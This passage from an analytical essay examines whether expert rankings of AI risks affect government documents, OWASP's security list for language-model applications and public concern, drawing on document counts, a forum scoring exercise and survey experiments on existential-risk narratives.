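| Power centralization | 21 | 1 | Yes |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | No |

Power centralization has the widest gap. Experts rank it fourth by mean severity, but only one of the 684 documents contains detailed measures against it. The government may be neglecting this risk, or it may be relying on antitrust law, which the collection mostly omits because it isn't specific to AI.

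Finance shows the same difficulty. The typical expert considered the industry extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 20% of the documents that discuss fraud and scams also mention finance. Banks must already follow many fraud rules that apply whether or not a criminal uses AI. Hung and colleagues therefore warn against treating low coverage as proof of weak regulation. Their collection also gives proposed laws the same weight as enacted ones, even if the proposals never pass.

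An AI model sorted the documents. The team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary from a Georgetown University research center. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that use governance language. An older page, the initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned readers to ignore the high count for "governance failure" because the model had misinterpreted the term. That risk appears in 267 of the federal documents, but the warning is a good reason to leave it out of the table.

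These counts can't show an effect of the expert ranking, because the last documents date from January 2026 and the ranking came out that June. A later count might. Suppose 20 documents a year discuss each of two similar risks, and a survey then puts one of them near the top and the other in the middle. If the yearly counts rise to 35 and 30, the ranking accounts for at most the difference between the two increases:

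(35 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 5 documents

Without the second risk for comparison, someone might attribute all 15 extra documents to the ranking, even though most of the increase came from a general rise in interest.

Researchers would also have to wait to see whether the ranking affects laws. One law in the collection took 664 days from proposal to enactment. At that pace, a bill introduced on the day the expert ranking came out would become law in the spring of 2028. Before then, researchers could look for signs such as bills or hearings that cite the ranking by name.

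*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, scores 21 governance instruments on how strongly they address each of 29 risks, from 0 if an instrument ignores the risk to 3 if its rules on that risk are backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and social risks scored close to zero, and the best coverage of risks from the most advanced models came from companies' voluntary policies. These are one person's scores, but unlike a count of documents that mention a risk, the scale gives a law with penalties more weight than a passing mention.

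A safeguard often can't be traced to a ranked risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected 831 proposed safeguards from 13 documents and found that many didn't specify which risk they were meant to reduce. The most common kind was testing and auditing, which could apply to almost any risk. A company that hires more auditors after reading a ranking may be responding to any of its entries or to none. The expert survey's team now plans to examine whether companies' responses are proportionate to experts' concern, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). That would reveal mismatches, but a match wouldn't prove that companies had followed the experts.

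*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI and found that areas it classed as high-risk accounted for 6% of academic papers and 4% of company papers. It attributes these low shares to commercial incentives and an ideology focused on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Either explanation could be right, but paper counts can't establish a motive. They are also an imperfect measure of spending, since a biology laboratory might spend millions of dollars on one paper while a computer scientist writes five with a laptop. Grant records, sorted by risk and compared before and after a major ranking, would better show where the money goes.

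### How OWASP's list reaches companies

OWASP can't require anyone to act on its list, so the list has an effect mainly when others build it into their tools, tests and paperwork. To make this easier, OWASP maps its entries to other frameworks, and the 2026 edition expands the mappings to NIST, MITRE ATLAS (a catalog of attacks on AI systems) and CWE (a standard list of software weaknesses). OWASP has also published a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks, and it runs a directory of AI security products. A company that has to report on its use of NIST's framework could use the mappings to show where its work on prompt injection fits.

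OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in the first 48 hours. The downloads are decent evidence of interest, but they don't show that anyone changed an application. Invicti and Mend.io quickly wrote guides to the list, so it does affect how security companies present their products.

Claims about wider use mostly come from people with something to sell. In OWASP's September announcement, the head of Evoke Security, a new sponsor, said OWASP "continues to be the first stop" for security teams. A vice president at Palo Alto Networks called the list a "guiding framework". Both may be right, since they talk to many customers, but neither gave an example of a customer who fixed a weakness because of its rank. Independent auditors could check by asking companies when and why they made security changes.

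Even if the list changes what companies do, the order may matter much less than which risks are on it. A mapping covers all ten risks, and a tester who works through the list will reach the tenth entry as well as the first. The 2026 edition makes it possible to test whether order matters, because improper output handling fell from fifth place to last. If developers of testing tools kept as many checks for it as before, its rank probably meant little to them. If they dropped checks for it but kept those for vector and embedding weaknesses, which slipped only from eighth to ninth, the order would seem to matter.

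The 2025 edition added leaks of a model's hidden instructions to the list, which allows a similar test of whether inclusion changes engineering. If developers added checks for such leaks to their tools soon afterward and cited OWASP as the reason, that would be good evidence that it does. Finding that the tools already had these checks would suggest that OWASP recorded what practitioners already did.

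### Whether catastrophes crowd out present harms

Some critics of catastrophe-first rankings believe that attention is limited and that warnings about extinction take it away from harms such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

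They divided participants into four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

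The items about existential risk did make people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, the same items should have lowered the ratings of present harms. The table compares people who read them with people who read nothing:

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of present harms | Change | Clear after correction for many tests? |
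|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| | | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

Only one of the six ratings fell. The drop just missed statistical significance, and the larger experiment a month later didn't reproduce it. In that experiment, people in every group also considered present harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias.

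The experiments are weaker evidence about rankings. Participants read a few headlines once, while a published ranking may influence an institution for years. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could report more worry about both catastrophes and discrimination. In a University of Zurich summary, Hoes carefully said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present ones.

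Institutions have to choose between risks even when their members worry about both. A legislative committee with ten days for AI hearings can't spend six on pandemics and six on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites researchers who argue that influential governance agendas have made present harms harder to see. Those researchers could be right even if the public stays worried about discrimination, because the officials who set the agendas can still spend their time on something else.

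A more direct experiment would give legislative staff or grant reviewers a fixed budget to divide among several risks. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read a ranking with catastrophes at the top, and the other half would read the same risks in alphabetical order. If the first group gave more to catastrophes, the experiment would also show which risks received less. The extra money might come mostly from discrimination, or from cybersecurity or some other risk that nobody in the dispute had thought to defend.
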